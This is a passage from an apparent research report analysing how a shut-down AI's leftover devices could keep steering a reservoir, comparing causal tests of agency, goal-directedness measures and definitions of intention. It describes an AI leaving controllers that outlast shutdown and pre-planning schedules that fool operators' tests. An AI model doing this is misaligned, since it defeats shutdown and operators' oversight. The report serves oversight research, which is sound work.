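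- Agents break ties in a fixed order, so they don't switch between equally good rules for no reason.
- Only decisions have mechanisms that terminal edges enter.
- The experimenter can make each variable depend on its direct causes in any deterministic way.

For a real leftover, the second and fifth are very demanding. The operators would have to be able to rewire the reservoir at will, and the planner would have to cope perfectly with every rewiring. The algorithm can detect a decision under weaker conditions, if the model includes something the process is trying to affect, some available change makes a different policy best, and the process can learn of the change and adapt. But the algorithm may then also report decisions where there are none.

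A small addition to the controller shows how that could happen. Suppose it also has a flow meter and a second rule, so that it sets V = 2 − W when the valve adds water and V = W − 2 when the valve drains it. It now passes the reversal. But if silt halves the valve's effect, it still sets V = 2 − W, and the level in dry weather is only 1. Someone who tested only the reversal would have called it an agent, but the silt reveals that it has only two rules and cannot produce a third. Operators should therefore try several changes, including some that the AI was unlikely to have prepared for.

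The first assumption also fails when a human and a robot share the same utility, because the algorithm then assigns all their decisions to one agent. If the operators also want the level at 2, the algorithm would treat them and a planner that the AI left behind as one agent.

### The verdicts side by side

The table gives the results for all four leftovers. The numbers are averages over the weather, compared with an AI that left nothing.

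| What the AI left | Total effect on the level | Effect through the valve | Responds to the rain | Adapts when the valve reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A surge | 1 | 0 | No | No |
| A timer | 1 | 1 | No | No |
| A fixed controller | 1 | 1 | Yes | No |
| A planner | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |

From left to right, each criterion excludes one more leftover than the one before it. The response test and the adaptation test give different results only for the controller, so the choice between them depends on whether the controller steers.

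Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that questions like this have no neutral answer. A policy that turns each input into an action is adaptive if any change in its output counts as adapting, but not if the policy itself has to change, since it always does the same thing with the same input. They conclude that we have to decide which changes count before we can call a system adaptive.

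The two tests are also more similar than they look. Let K be 1 when the valve works normally and −1 when somebody has reversed it. In both cases, the planner's behaviour is V = K(2 − W), which is one fixed function of K and W. Described this way, the planner keeps the same policy and responds to K just as the controller responds to W. The reversal tests adaptation only if we treat K as a mechanism rather than as an input.

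MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, make this a formal objection to the discovery algorithm. Kenton and colleagues leave open what makes a variable a mechanism, so the same mouse can be modelled with or without labelled mechanisms. The algorithm finds an agent in the first model and none in the second. The objection is fair, and it adds to Kenton and colleagues' own point that the verdict depends on the chosen variables. In practice, the distinction between mechanisms and other variables is often clear enough. The rain varies from day to day, whereas the direction of the valve stays the same until somebody rebuilds it.

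### The thermostat problem

Kenton and colleagues argue that a thermostat is not an agent by itself, but that the thermostat together with the process that created it is, because the designers would have designed it differently if they had known that the heater would cool the room. Similarly, in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from rewards, they count the training process as an agent but generally not the policy it produces, because the policy no longer changes once training stops. In their view, simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

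That works well for a thermostat on a wall, but it has an odd consequence when the creator is an AI that has been shut down. The day before the shutdown, if someone reversed the valve, the AI would replace the controller's rule 2 − W with W − 2, so the AI and controller together count as an agent that aims for a level of 2. The day after, nobody would replace the rule, so the pair no longer adapts and doesn't count as an agent under the test. Yet the controller runs the same program on both days, the valve settings are the same in the same weather, and the level is still the one the AI chose.

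The verdict has some merit, because the shutdown ended the AI's ability to react to interference. If the operators reverse the valve or dig a second channel, the controller can't counter the change. They can defeat the controller with any change the AI didn't provide for, but such a change wouldn't necessarily defeat the planner.

But until the operators make such a change, the controller produces the same levels as the planner, and operators who took "no agent" to mean "no influence" could leave the AI's target in force for decades. The adaptation test works well for finding out whether what remains can work around the people in charge. Because it can miss that the halted AI's target still governs the water, the response test is better for checking that, even though the wooden gate also passes it.

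One could try to restore the verdict by including the controller's history, but this would also count effects that the AI planned in advance and that nothing has adjusted since. If the valve had worked differently while the AI was running, the AI would have written a different rule. This separates the controller from the gate, whose builder didn't choose the wood for its swelling. But an AI that chose the size of its surge to suit the channel would also have chosen a different size for a different channel.

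Someone else can also take over the creator's role. If the operators maintain the controller, they will reprogram it after the reversal, and together they and the controller form a new agent. They may restore the level to 2 only because the manual the AI wrote gives that number. In that case, the operators themselves adapt the controller, but to a target that still comes from the AI.

A language model with frozen weights is harder to classify than a thermostat. Its weights define one fixed function from everything it has read to its next output, so one could say that its policy never changes. If it controls the valve, one could also describe its policy as its current rule for turning rain into valve settings, which may well change when it reads in a maintenance report that the valve now works backwards. The second description is more useful after a shutdown, because it helps predict whether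 the level will return to 2 once the operators have interfered.

An AI could also leave behind several programs that each look harmless alone. Kenton and colleagues discuss actor-critic, a common reinforcement learning design. The actor chooses whichever action the critic rates most highly, and the critic only tries to predict the reward accurately. Together they maximise the reward, although neither is trying to. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proves, for a one-step version, that a simpler model with a single reward-maximising agent faithfully describes the pair. Operators who checked each program separately for a goal involving the water level could miss the agent that the programs form together.

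Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a result in the other direction. They call an agent non-trivial if its rule changes in at least some circumstances. They need this qualification because any variable maximises a utility that is the same whatever happens. If none of the parts ever changes its rule, treating them as one unit does not produce a non-trivial agent, as long as the simpler model preserves every difference between the inputs and every change to the simpler model corresponds to a change in the detailed one. Under those conditions, for example, a group of timers and fixed controllers does not form a non-trivial agent.

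### Measuring goal-directedness by degree

Both tests so far give a yes or a no. MacDermott and colleagues instead propose a score, maximum entropy goal-directedness, based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. The score measures how much better we can predict a system's decisions by assuming it pursues a given utility function than by guessing at random.

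For a single decision, the calculation has three steps:

1. For each strength β, predict that the system chooses option d with a probability proportional to exp(β × the expected utility of d). If β = 0, the prediction is a random guess. As β grows, the prediction approaches the best option.
2. Find the β that predicts the actual decisions best, using the average logarithm of the probability that the prediction gave to what the system did.
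3. Subtract the value for a random guess among the n options, which is log(1/n).

This family of predictions assumes as little as possible beyond how well the system does. It covers incompetent agents, so a system can get a positive score without being optimal. In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on one side and can move towards it or away from it. If it moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction has an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a random guess, so the score is 0.19. If it always moves towards the cheese, the score is log 2, or about 0.69, which is the maximum for two options.

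Suppose the reservoir's valve has five settings, from −2 to 2, and the utility is minus the distance between the level and 2. The maximum score is then log 5, or about 1.61.

| What the AI left | Score with the normal valve | Score with the reversed valve |
|---|---|---|
| A timer | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| A fixed controller | 1.61 | 0.06 |
| A planner | 1.61 | 1.61 |

With the normal valve, the fixed controller gets the maximum score of 1.61, the same as the planner. The score therefore shows that the AI's target still predicts every movement of the valve, which the adaptation test does not detect. The wooden gate would also score 1.61, since it has the same function. The timer scores 0.15 because a constant setting of 1 keeps the level a little closer to 2 than random settings would.

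When the valve is reversed, the controller's score falls to the timer's. Both do slightly worse than random, and their scores are positive only because the measure also counts consistently missing a target as evidence of a goal. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such scores a minus sign.

They say the measure's main drawback, compared with the work of Kenton and colleagues, is that it depends on current conditions, and they suggest that calculating it under interventions might help. The right-hand column shows the result for one intervention, and it separates the planner from the controller, as the adaptation test did. Reporting both columns is probably better than choosing between them, because a high score that collapses when the valve changes describes the controller more accurately than either "agent" or "no agent" does.

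The scores depend heavily on which target we test for. Suppose we test the timer for a utility that ranks a level of 3 first, 1 second and all others tied for last. A setting of 1 is then the uniquely best choice in any weather, and the timer's score rises from 0.15 to the maximum of 1.61. MacDermott and colleagues point out that, with enough freedom in choosing the utility, any deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions. Operators can use the measure sensibly if they know from the AI's records that it was aiming for 2, but if they search for whichever target fits best, they will find one for almost any device.

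Hitting an easy target also provides less evidence. MacDermott and colleagues tested optimal policies in a small grid world where an agent must reach a goal while wind pushes it towards a cliff. The score was 37.8 when the goal was one square, 21.4 for two squares, 16.8 for three and 18.9 for four. Similarly, even if it never failed, a device that keeps the reservoir anywhere between 1 and 3 would score lower for that goal than a device that holds it at exactly 2 would score for its own.

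Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that the measure doesn't distinguish having a goal from being able to reach it. They put the mouse in a grid without any cheese, where all behaviour is equally good, so a mouse searching for cheese gets the same score as one wandering about. MacDermott and colleagues had proved that the score is 0 whenever a system can't affect the utility, and they list this among the measure's merits. But the objection has force for a leftover program, because the planner's score would drop to 0 if the operators disconnected the valve and return to 1.61 once someone reconnected it.

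Rajcic and Søgaard also ask how fine-grained a goal is. A mouse might be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger. They conclude that such scores measure how well a model fits a system and can't be objective. MacDermott and colleagues make the milder claim that the score measures how much evidence the chosen variables provide, so a low score may mean only that someone measured the wrong thing.

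*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to separate ability from effort. It estimates a model's capabilities, then compares the model's performance on a task with what full use of those capabilities would achieve. A score of 1 means the model uses its capabilities fully, and 0 means it performs no better than chance. A planner with a poor rain gauge could therefore score 1 even if the level often missed the target of 2. This measure would help if the AI had left a language-model agent in charge of the valve, because the agent's mistakes would no longer hide its persistence.

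All these methods infer goals from behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that behaviour identifies a goal only under strong assumptions, including that the agent acts optimally and that the observer can design the environments. It proposes looking for representations of the goal inside the model instead. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) similarly criticises Kenton and colleagues, and others who model agents from the outside, because predicting what a system does doesn't explain the mechanism that makes it do so.

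The reservoir's two devices are simple enough that anyone who can read their programs can tell them apart without touching the valve. The planner's program contains an estimate of how the valve affects the water and a step that recomputes the rule when that estimate changes. The controller's program contains only a single subtraction.

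## What if the steering was done before the shutdown?

A program that contains only a fixed number looks harmless, but an AI may have chosen the number because it knew what was coming. Suppose the reservoir's AI has a forecast F of the rain and, just before it halts, sets the timer to

V = 2 − F.

If the forecast is always right, the level is W + 2 − W = 2 whatever the weather, as with the fixed controller or the planner. This example is original to this reference, as are the other reservoir calculations below and the use of published definitions to judge a halted AI.

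Nothing steers the level after the shutdown, according to both the response test and the adaptation test. After a dry forecast, the timer opens the valve by 2 even if it then rains, in which case the level rises to 4. If somebody reverses the valve, the timer drains 2 instead of adding 2, and the level in dry weather drops to −2.

Records of past days would be the same for this timer and the fixed controller, because in both cases the valve opened by 2 on every dry day and stayed shut on every wet one. But with the controller, the rain determines the valve setting, whereas with the timer, yesterday's weather pattern determines both the rain and, through the forecast, the valve setting. The AI finished responding to the weather before it halted.

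An AI can also plan for a change before the shutdown instead of adapting to it afterwards. If it predicts that the operators will reverse the valve on Friday, it can program the timer to use F − 2 from Friday onwards. It can even make a timer look like a controller. Suppose the AI knows that the operators plan to test the valve by diverting the rain on Monday. It sets Monday's opening to 2, so the operators see the valve open just as they cut off the rain, and they may conclude that the valve is responding to the change. They can avoid this mistake by tossing a coin after the halt to decide whether to divert the rain, since the AI can't have known how the coin would land.

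### How good the forecast has to be

Suppose the forecast is right with probability a in both dry and wet weather. If the AI still uses V = 2 − F, the level is 2 when the forecast is right and 0 or 4 when it is wrong, so the average squared distance from 2 is 4(1 − a). The ordinary timer, which adds 1 in any weather, always misses by 1, so its average squared distance is 1. If the forecast is less than 75% accurate, the AI would therefore do better to ignore it.

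A more careful AI would set the valve to 2 minus the rain it expects on average. After a dry forecast it expects 2(1 − a), so it sets V = 2a, and after a wet forecast it sets V = 2(1 − a). This lowers the mean squared miss to 4a(1 − a).

| Accuracy | V after a dry forecast | V after a wet forecast | Miss if right | Miss if wrong | Mean squared miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
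| 90% | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.36 |
| 75% | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At 50% accuracy the forecast is worthless, and the result is the ordinary timer. As the forecast improves, the timer moves from running regardless of the weather to matching the controller, with no sharp boundary between the two.

Forecasts also get worse the further ahead they reach. Suppose the AI leaves a schedule for many days, and the forecast's advantage over guessing, 2a − 1, starts at 1 and halves every five days. The mean squared miss is 1 − (2a − 1)², so it reaches 0.75 on day 5 and about 0.94 on day 10. The schedule is then hardly better than an ordinary timer, while the controller still holds the level at exactly 2. Steering by forecast therefore fades on its own, at least for something as unpredictable as rain. If tides filled the reservoir, the AI could leave a schedule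 that worked for years, because tides can be predicted that far ahead.

### What the AI was trying to do

Tests on the timer can't reveal the forecast behind its setting, but we could ask why the AI chose that setting. One relevant concept is Everitt and colleagues' instrumental control incentive. An optimal agent has this incentive on a variable if a different decision would change the agent's expected utility through that variable. Path-specific objectives remove this incentive.

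Suppose the valve draws its water from a pond full of fish, and the AI's utility is U = −(Y − 2)². Leaving out the rain, the diagram is:

```
forecast (F) ──► valve (D) ──► level (Y) ──► utility (U)
                     │
                     └───────► pond (P)
```

After a dry forecast, the best setting is 2, which gives a level of 2 and a utility of 0. With the valve shut, the level would be 0, and changing only the level to that value would lower the utility to −4. The AI therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the level. It has none on the pond, because no path in the graph leads from the pond to the utility, so changing only the pond leaves the utility at 0. This is true even if the AI knows that it is draining the pond.

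This incentive describes what a competent agent would want in the AI's position, but the AI that was shut down may not have been competent. Definitions of intention are instead about the policy an agent actually followed.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from the idea that an agent intends an effect if it would have acted differently had the effect been out of its hands. Ryan Carey's doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), puts their condition in terms of policies. An agent that followed π instead of a worse policy π′ intended to affect the variables Z if

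E_π′[U_{Z_π}] ≥ E_π[U]

and no smaller set of variables would satisfy this. The left-hand side is the utility of the alternative if the variables in Z were guaranteed to turn out as they do under π.

Let π be the perfect forecast timer and π′ a valve that stays shut. If the level were guaranteed to be 2, a shut valve would also give a utility of 0, so the AI intended to affect the level. If instead only the pond's state were guaranteed, the level with the valve shut would be 0 in dry weather and the average utility would be −2, so the AI did not intend to drain the pond. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025), which develops a logic of intention, similarly starts from the view that agents don't intend every side effect they foresee.

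Z sometimes has to contain several variables. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, Louis plants a bomb at a table where Rufus and Sibella are going to have lunch, and he would gain equally from either death. If only one of them were certain to die anyway, he would still plant the bomb to kill the other. He would have no reason to plant it only if both deaths were guaranteed, so he intended both.

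The result also depends on which alternative the action is compared with. In another example, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative was not working, he intended both to earn the money and to impress her, but if it was another job at the same pay, he intended only to impress her. Likewise, if an operator would have held the reservoir at 2 without the AI, then compared with that operator, the AI did not intend to affect the level.

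### Intending a particular outcome

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add that an agent intends to bring about a particular value of a variable if it intended to affect the variable and that value is the best one it thought possible. *The Reasons that Agents Act*, by Ward and colleagues, gives a counterexample. Suppose a recommender wants its user to keep watching, and the best possible outcome is that the user falls asleep with the app on. By the 2018 definition, the recommender intends only this outcome, which it can't influence, so the watching it causes doesn't count as intended.

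Ward and colleagues instead guarantee outcomes only in the cases where this is needed to make the alternative equally good. They prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. The converse is false, because the AI's decision is an actual cause of the drained pond but the AI doesn't cause it intentionally. By their definition, the AI with the forecast intentionally causes the level of 2 in dry weather but not in wet weather, because in wet weather the level would have been 2 even with the valve shut.

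The agent's own model matters because agents can be mistaken. In another example from the same paper, a different Louis is on his way to kill his uncle when he accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused the death, but he did not intend to kill him that way.

Operators usually can't read an AI's model of the world, so Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural version, in which one guarantees the outcome and sees whether the agent acts differently. When a user told GPT-4 of a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, it told the user to call for help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended to get the user medical attention. The reservoir's operators could similarly run a saved copy of the AI in a sandbox, tell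 it that the level will stay at 2 whatever it does, and see whether it still sets the timer.

The result can be misleading, though. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user claimed to already know how to make it. Taken literally, this means that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the user's claim may instead have changed what GPT-4 recognised in the text, or how it weighed being helpful against being harmless.

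Knowing the AI's assigned task cannot replace such a test. Researchers trained one agent to collect a coin at the end of a video game level, but when they put the coin right in front of the agent, it carried on to the end of the level. By the behavioural definition, it had not intended to get the coin.

Intention is less clearly defined for an agent with no model of consequences, such as one that has learned by trial and error which timer settings lead to reward. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) argues that such agents can still intend outcomes, and suggests a test based on disappointment for those that estimate their future reward. The fixed controller has no reasons of its own, but we can look at the reason for its design. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) counts an outcome as intentional if causing it is the reason for an algorithm's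 architecture. The AI wrote the rule 2 − W to keep the level at 2, so by this standard the AI intended the level even though the controller can't intend anything.

### Predictable side effects

The fish die whether or not the AI meant to drain their pond. Carey therefore defines a broader concept, the impact incentive. An agent has one on X, relative to a baseline policy π′, if every optimal policy π satisfies

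E[δ(X_π, X_π′)] > c,

where δ measures distance and c is a threshold. A graph permits this incentive exactly when both X and some utility lie downstream of the decision, even if no path connects X to the utility. (The thesis's definition restricts X to variables that are not downstream of the decision, but this must be a slip, because its theorem requires the opposite.)

With the shut valve as the baseline, the forecast timer lowers the pond by 2 in dry weather and by 0 in wet weather, or 1 on average. The AI therefore has an impact incentive on the pond for any threshold below 1. But if another setting had given the same level without affecting the pond, the AI would have had no such incentive, even if it drained the pond anyway. To judge what a halted AI actually did, we would have to replace "every optimal policy" with the policy it followed. We would then be measuring the total effect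 again, which never quite reaches zero in a detailed enough model.

Carey also points out that penalising such effects can create an incentive to steer. If designers subtract utility for changes to the pond, the AI's utility depends on the pond, so the AI acquires an instrumental control incentive on it. The reservoir's AI might then leave a second device to keep the pond at its old level, so a penalty meant to reduce side effects would produce more steering.

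These concepts separate effects that the AI wanted from effects that it didn't. Either kind can be a steered effect or an effect in motion. Suppose an AI released the surge because it wanted the water as high as possible. It intended the higher level, although no device adjusts anything afterwards.

| | The AI intended it | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| No device responds | The surge raises the level | The surge destroys a footbridge |
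| A device responds to the rain | The controller holds the level at 2 | The controller drains the pond |

The pond loses 2 in each dry spell for as long as the controller runs, though the AI was never interested in the pond. An investigator would have to test for responses to find this damage and examine the AI's goals to find the intended surge.

### Switching off and aborting

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Abortable plans*, distinguishes shutting down an AI from aborting its plan, and the distinction doesn't depend on the AI's reasons. In his example, an AI has to paint a car pink and does so by building microscopic machines that copy themselves. Pressing the shutdown button stops the AI, but the machines it has already made may carry on. An AI with an abort button would have built the machines so that, at any time, an abort instruction makes all of them destroy themselves, including the copies,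 with very little further action by the AI.

The aim is for the partly completed plan and the abort together to have minimal impact on the world. In the notation for total effects, this means

Y_{π, abort}(u) ≈ Y_0(u).

This is the earlier condition for the end of influence, except that it applies after an active clean-up and requires only approximate equality.

The machines also show a weakness in tests for steering. If they double in number every hour, a single machine becomes about 17 million in a day. Yet if they copy themselves in the same way whatever happens, the tests would put them in the same class as the surge, because they respond to nothing. Machines with a working abort mechanism respond to the abort signal, so a test that counted every response would classify these safer machines as steering and the more dangerous ones as merely in motion. Operators want machines to respond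 to their stop signals, so they need to treat those responses separately.

The order in which the operators press the buttons also matters. In Yudkowsky's description, the AI still has a little to do after it receives the abort instruction. If the operators halt the AI before sending that instruction, there may be nothing left to pass it on to the machines, unless they can receive it directly.

### Can people still stop or reverse it?

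Yudkowsky's distinction suggests that we could ask whether people can still stop or reverse what the AI left behind, rather than whether the AI steered or wanted the effect. Stopping it means preventing any further effects. Reversing it means taking an available action h for which Y_h(u) = Y_0(u) from then on.

Suppose the operators can disconnect the valve and drain water through a spillway. They can stop the forecast timer, the fixed controller and the planner by disconnecting the valve, then drain whatever water these have added. They can't switch off the surge, but they can reverse it by draining 1 through the spillway. Without the spillway, they can do nothing about the surge, even though it is the clearest case of an effect in motion. If they have a spillway but can't reach the valve, the planner is the hardest to deal with, because it can work out a new rule that replaces the water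 they drain.

This is more useful to operators than a verdict on steering because it shows where they need to act and how soon. It also works for the forecast timer, which operators can disconnect whether its setting came from a skilled prediction or a lucky guess. Nayebi similarly gives an agent separate objectives for keeping its off switch accessible and for having low impact, and an agent can do well on one and badly on the other.

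However, reversibility has serious problems as a definition of influence. If the AI caused the same surge at two reservoirs, the surge would count as lasting influence only at the one without a spillway. Curing a patient would count as lasting influence because nobody can, or should, bring back the disease. Conversely, people may be able to reverse an effect but have no wish to, because the AI persuaded them to keep it. If the AI wrote a manual recommending a level of 2, the operators could throw it away at any time, but they may follow it for decades. And to reverse an effect exactly, people need to know what would have happened without the AI, which a forecast or a controller can make harder to reconstruct.

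### Should planned effects count?

The best argument for counting planned effects as residual influence is that if we excluded them, less of an AI's influence would count the better it was at planning. An AI that can't predict the rain has to leave behind a controller that responds to it, which the response test can detect, but an AI that can predict the rain can produce the same water level with a timer and pass the test. An AI that expected the test would therefore have a reason to plan ahead. We wouldn't excuse Louis because his bomb doesn't react to what Rufus does, since it didn't need to react when Louis already knew where Rufus would have lunch.

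*corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*, a list of design principles for controllable AI, also supports looking beyond the period in which an AI acts. It treats what an AI's solutions will do over the next year as a separate safety question, even if the AI is looking for solutions to a one-day problem.

On the other hand, an AI that did its job well would then never stop influencing the world. The car stays pink, as its owner wanted, and no shutdown could change that. One could exempt the consequences that people wanted, but Yudkowsky argues in Arbital's *Low impact* that this is hard to do without judging which consequences are good. If we exempt everything that follows from the painting because we want people to notice that their cars are pink, we also exempt the spread of paint made of machines that copy themselves. One could instead exempt only effects that are typical of the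 task, but Yudkowsky objects that if the task is to shut down a nuclear plant, we would want the AI to prevent a release of radioactivity, not to aim for the typical consequences.

Counting planned effects also hides what the shutdown achieved, which is that the AI can no longer correct its schedule. Any change it didn't foresee will make the schedule fail. Carey lists persistent influence among the possible failures of shutdown, but that influence comes from copies of the AI, which could still make such corrections.

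If residual influence is defined broadly as any effect that outlasts the AI, planned effects clearly count. Calling them continuing control is harder to justify when the plan is a rain schedule that is nearly useless after ten days. It is much easier to justify if the AI could also predict the operators, because a schedule that already allows for everything they are likely to try would leave them in much the same position as a planner that reacts to them would.

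## Do the verdicts depend on which variables the model contains?

Every verdict so far relies on the same list of variables: what the AI left behind (L), the rain (W), the water already on its way (R), the valve (V) and the level (Y). Another modeller could describe the same reservoir accurately with a different list, but some of the verdicts would change. The examples below, and the tests of published proposals on the reservoir, are original to this report.

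### Leaving variables out

Suppose a modeller has records of what the AI left (L), the rain (W) and the level, but not of the channel or the valve. The level is then a direct function of L and W, equal to W + 1 for the surge or the timer and 2 for the controller or the planner. Every intervention on L or W produces the same level as before, so the total effect still averages 1 in all four cases.

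The effect through the valve is now undefined rather than zero, because its definition starts by selecting arrows, and the only arrow out of L now goes straight to Y. The response test has no valve setting to examine either. A modeller who applied it to the level instead would find that the level responds to the rain in the surge and timer cases but not in the controller and planner cases, because those two devices hold the level steady.

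The two-rocks example showed that a model may need an extra variable to settle which of two competing causes was responsible. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, compare this variable to evidence in a murder trial, such as which side of the victim the bullet entered. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) recommends including variables that describe the mechanism by which a cause works, especially if there is more than one mechanism, but only as a heuristic.

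The values a variable can take also matter. Halpern and Hitchcock describe soldiers who obey the higher-ranking officer when a sergeant and a major give conflicting orders. If the only possible values are "march" and "no order", the orders can never conflict, so the model can't represent whom the soldiers obey. Similarly, the planner and the fixed controller differ only if the valve's effect changes, so a model in which the valve always works normally can't distinguish them.

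### Recoding the valve

A model with fewer variables contains less information, so it is no surprise that some questions become unanswerable. But a change that loses no information can also alter a verdict. Let

V′ = V + W,

which is the water from the valve and the rain together. Anyone who knows W and V′ can recover V by subtraction. The level is now Y = R + V′.

| What the AI left | V if W = 0 | V if W = 2 | V′ if W = 0 | V′ if W = 2 |
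|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| A surge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| A timer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| A fixed controller | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| A planner | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Under the timer, V′ is 1 + W, so the response test now detects a response to the rain, but under the controller V′ is always 2, so the test detects none. The test detects a response even when the AI left nothing behind, because V′ equals W when the valve is shut.

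Both models describe the reservoir correctly, because under the controller V responds to the rain and V′ does not. Halpern and Hitchcock say that once someone has chosen the variables, the world determines which equations are correct, but that no set of variables is uniquely correct.

The two models do differ in what counts as setting one variable, because holding a variable constant in one model means making its counterpart in the other depend on W. Holding V′ at 2 in all weather requires setting V to 2 − W, which is exactly the controller's rule. Holding V at 1 requires setting V′ to 1 + W.

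Spirtes's *Variable Definition and Causal Inference* describes the same symmetry with two particles at positions P₁ and P₂. Let C = 2P₁ + P₂ and D = P₁ + 2P₂. If the positions are 2 and 3, then C = 7 and D = 8. Moving only the first particle to 0 changes C to 3 and D to 6. Lowering C to 4 while keeping D at 8 moves the particles to 0 and 4. Either pair of variables describes the system completely, and changing just one variable in a pair changes both variables in the other.

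*Green and grue causal variables* extends this result to linear structural equation models in general and considers whether a preference for simpler causal systems could help select the variables. In the reservoir example, that preference would favor V′. The original graph has six arrows: from L to R and V, from W to V and Y, and from R and V to Y. The recoded graph has five, because all of the rain's influence now goes through V′.

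The original variables also cause problems for programs that infer causal graphs from data. Spirtes explains that these programs usually assume faithfulness, which rules out cases where two causal paths happen to cancel. But the controller works by making two paths cancel. The rain raises the level directly and lowers it by the same amount through the valve, so the level is independent of the rain. A program that assumed faithfulness would therefore have to reject the correct graph for V, and the assumption would be more misleading the better a leftover device regulated the level.

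### What survives a change of variables

The change to V′ doesn't alter the effect through the valve. We calculate that effect by comparing the actual V′ with its baseline value, W, while R stays at 0. The difference is (V + W) − W = V, because subtracting the baseline removes the rain that the recoding added.

The verdict can change even when a recoding loses no information. Suppose we keep R but replace V with T = R + V, the total water added by what the AI left behind. We can still recover V as T − R, and the level is Y = W + T. Everything the AI left behind now affects the level through T, so the surge's effect through T is 1, whereas its effect through V was 0.

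The adaptation test also has a weakness, because its verdict depends on whether the model records the valve's setting, V, or the water delivered, Q = KV. Anyone who knows K can convert one into the other. K is 1 for a normal valve and −1 for a reversed one, and the planner sets V = K(2 − W), so its Q is K²(2 − W) = 2 − W both before and after the reversal. The controller always sets V = 2 − W, so its Q changes from 2 − W to W − 2. A model that records Q therefore shows the controller changing its rule and the planner keeping the same one, which is the opposite of what a model that records V shows.

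A defender of the test can reasonably reply that, if the action is delivering water, reversing the valve changes how the device produces the action but not the action's consequences. Delivered water still raises the level. A proper test would change a later step, such as how the delivered water affects the level, and then only the planner would adapt. So the test can give the right verdict in both descriptions, but it requires a different experiment in each.

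| Change to the model | Total effect on the level | Effect through the valve or its replacement | Which respond to the rain | Which change their rule when the valve reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in all four cases | 0 for the surge, 1 for the rest | Controller, planner | Planner |
| Leave out R and V | Same | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined |
| V + W instead of V | Same | Same | Surge, timer | Same |
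| R + V instead of V | Same | 1 in all four cases | Same | Same |
| Water delivered instead of setting | Same | Same | Same | Controller, timer |

The total effect is the same in every row because none of these changes affects L, W or Y. Changing Y could alter the size of the effect, for example if the model recorded only whether there was a flood. But if we recode the whole later state of the world without losing information, two states are equal exactly when their recoded versions are equal. So a definition on which influence ends when the AI makes no difference to anything gives the same verdict in every lossless description. This is the most stable definition so far, but under it influence hardly ever ends.

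### Is agency relative to a model?

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that whether their algorithm labels a variable a decision, a utility or a chance event depends on which other variables the model includes. Their example has three variables: a blueprint for a thermometer, the finished thermometer, and whether its readings are correct. With all three in the model, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is a utility. Removing the blueprint makes the thermometer the decision, because its makers would have built a different one for a different temperature scale. If correctness is removed instead, the thermometer becomes the utility. Kenton and colleagues consider all three descriptions reasonable.

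The fixed controller is in the same position as the thermometer. The AI would have rewritten the controller's rule if the valve had reversed before the halt, but nobody rewrites it if the valve reverses afterwards. In a model that leaves out the design stage, the algorithm therefore labels the valve setting a decision if the reversal comes before the halt and finds no agent if it comes later. The modeller has to specify when the reversal happens.

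Leaving out mechanisms, the variables that describe how other variables depend on each other, can also change a safety verdict. Everitt and colleagues proposed training a recommender on the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. In their diagram, the recommender has no incentive to change the user's opinions. But Kenton and colleagues point out that developers might build the model from past users' clicks. If so, a change in how people react to posts would change the predicted clicks, and therefore the recommender's policy. The recommender would then be adapting to the way it influences people. The original diagram is the same whether or not the model is built from past users' clicks, and only a graph that includes the mechanisms shows the difference.

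Abel and colleagues argue more generally that every measurement of agency is relative to a reference frame. They start from a common account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts its behaviour to them. In their view, establishing each of these properties requires a prior commitment, and a reference frame is the set of these four commitments.

They illustrate the choice of boundary with an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a person's stick may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. For a learning program, the boundary could include the random number generator and the whole neural network, or only the last few layers, and moving it changes quantities such as the best policy. The planner's boundary can also be drawn in different places. If it includes the part that estimates how well the valve works, the planner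 revises its rule; otherwise, the planner is a fixed function of the estimate and the rain.

To explain what makes something the source of an action, they contrast a bird flapping its wings with a wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it. The energy for the fall came from the ball and its operator. In less obvious cases, they rely on Kenton and colleagues' causal method, so the answer depends on which variables the model contains. For example, if we leave out the planner's valve, the algorithm no longer finds an agent.

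Every system fits some goal, so we have to commit to a principle for setting aside empty goals. For example, we could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20° has the goal of setting it to 20°, and a reward that is always zero is consistent with any behaviour.

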